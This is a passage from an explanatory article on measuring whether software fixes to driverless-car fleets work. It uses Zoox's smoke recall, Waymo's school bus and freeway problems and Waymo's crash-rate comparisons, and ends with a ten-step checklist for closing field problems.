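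Zoox was fastest, but its fleet can provide very little evidence about whether the fix worked. The software had been in service for about two months when its only known smoke event happened. If such events came once every two months on average and the update did nothing, the next two months would still have a 37% chance of passing without one. It would take six months without an event to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests with real or simulated smoke.

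The regulator also saw Zoox's single event differently because it could compare companies. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, the week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

Each of the two Waymo updates contained several changes. The freeway update improved the recognition of construction zones, changed priorities and reduced speed, and Waymo also changed its operations and remote assistance. If the cars now stay out of construction zones, the fleet's record won't show which change was responsible, or which ones the next release must preserve.

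Waymo took its cars off freeways within a day of the May events, but it kept driving during school bus hours. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman condemned the decision to keep driving, arguing that a car can always wait to move until the bus has closed its door and turned off its signals. Waymo disagreed with the school district's assessment of the risk. A pause of eight hours a day would also have moved some passengers into cars with human drivers, who crash more often. But Waymo could have considered a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets on bus routes during those hours, which seems the better choice while nobody knows whether a fix works.

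### What crash rates can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares them with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
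| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

This is strong evidence that the fleet as a whole, across its many updates, injures fewer people than human drivers would. Crash rates can also reveal a very bad release. At four million miles a week, the fleet has about 2.7 crashes with injuries a week, so a version that doubled the rate would probably stand out within about a month.

These crash figures are almost no help in judging whether the school bus fix worked. Waymo knows of no collisions caused by the faulty behaviour, so a car that passes a stopped bus usually doesn't affect them. Even a serious crash would barely change them. The table's figures imply that Waymo cars had about three crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. One more, such as a crash that seriously injured a child beside a bus, would change "95% fewer" to "93% fewer".

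When The Independent asked about the school buses, a Waymo spokesperson cited a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians and reported "material improvement" since the update. Answering the question required a rate for that improvement, which the spokesperson did not give.

The freeway problem is even harder to see in this comparison, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. The average also hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

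Cumulative figures are also slow to show change. In an earlier edition, Waymo reported an injury crash rate of 0.74 per million miles after about 170 million miles. For the cumulative rate to fall to 0.67, the rate over the next 100 million miles must have been about 0.55. The human benchmark for those added miles was also lower, which suggests the roads were easier. Relative to the benchmark, the rate fell by about 14%, which could easily be chance.

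Measuring how much the development cycle itself contributed would require comparing the fleet with a similar one that received no updates.

### A checklist for closing a field problem

1. Describe the problem as something that happens on the road, such as "the car passes a stopped school bus", and keep counting every case whatever its cause.
2. Restrict operation at once where the harm could be serious. Write down what evidence will lift the restriction.
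3. Search the records of earlier versions for the same behaviour, so that the fix has a baseline older than the fault.
4. Count the encounters as well as the failures. For each failure, note the software version, the place, and how you learned of it.
5. Ask the people who would notice failures that your monitors miss, such as school districts, police and fire services. If they start looking harder halfway through, compare only cases that you would have found in both periods.
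6. Before release, decide how far the rate must fall and how many encounters it will take to show this. If the old rate was 2 per 1,000, about 1,500 encounters without a failure show that it has fallen, and 15,000 show that it has fallen by 90%.
7. Start the "after" period for each car when that car receives the update, and don't tell anyone the problem is solved while other cars still run the old version.
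8. Sort the remaining failures by cause, including mistakes by remote operators. Give each cause its own repair and its own count.
9. For events too rare to measure in service, stage them on a test track or in simulation, and vary the conditions beyond those of the original incident.
10. Have someone outside the team that wrote the fix decide when to close the problem, and record which new event would reopen it.
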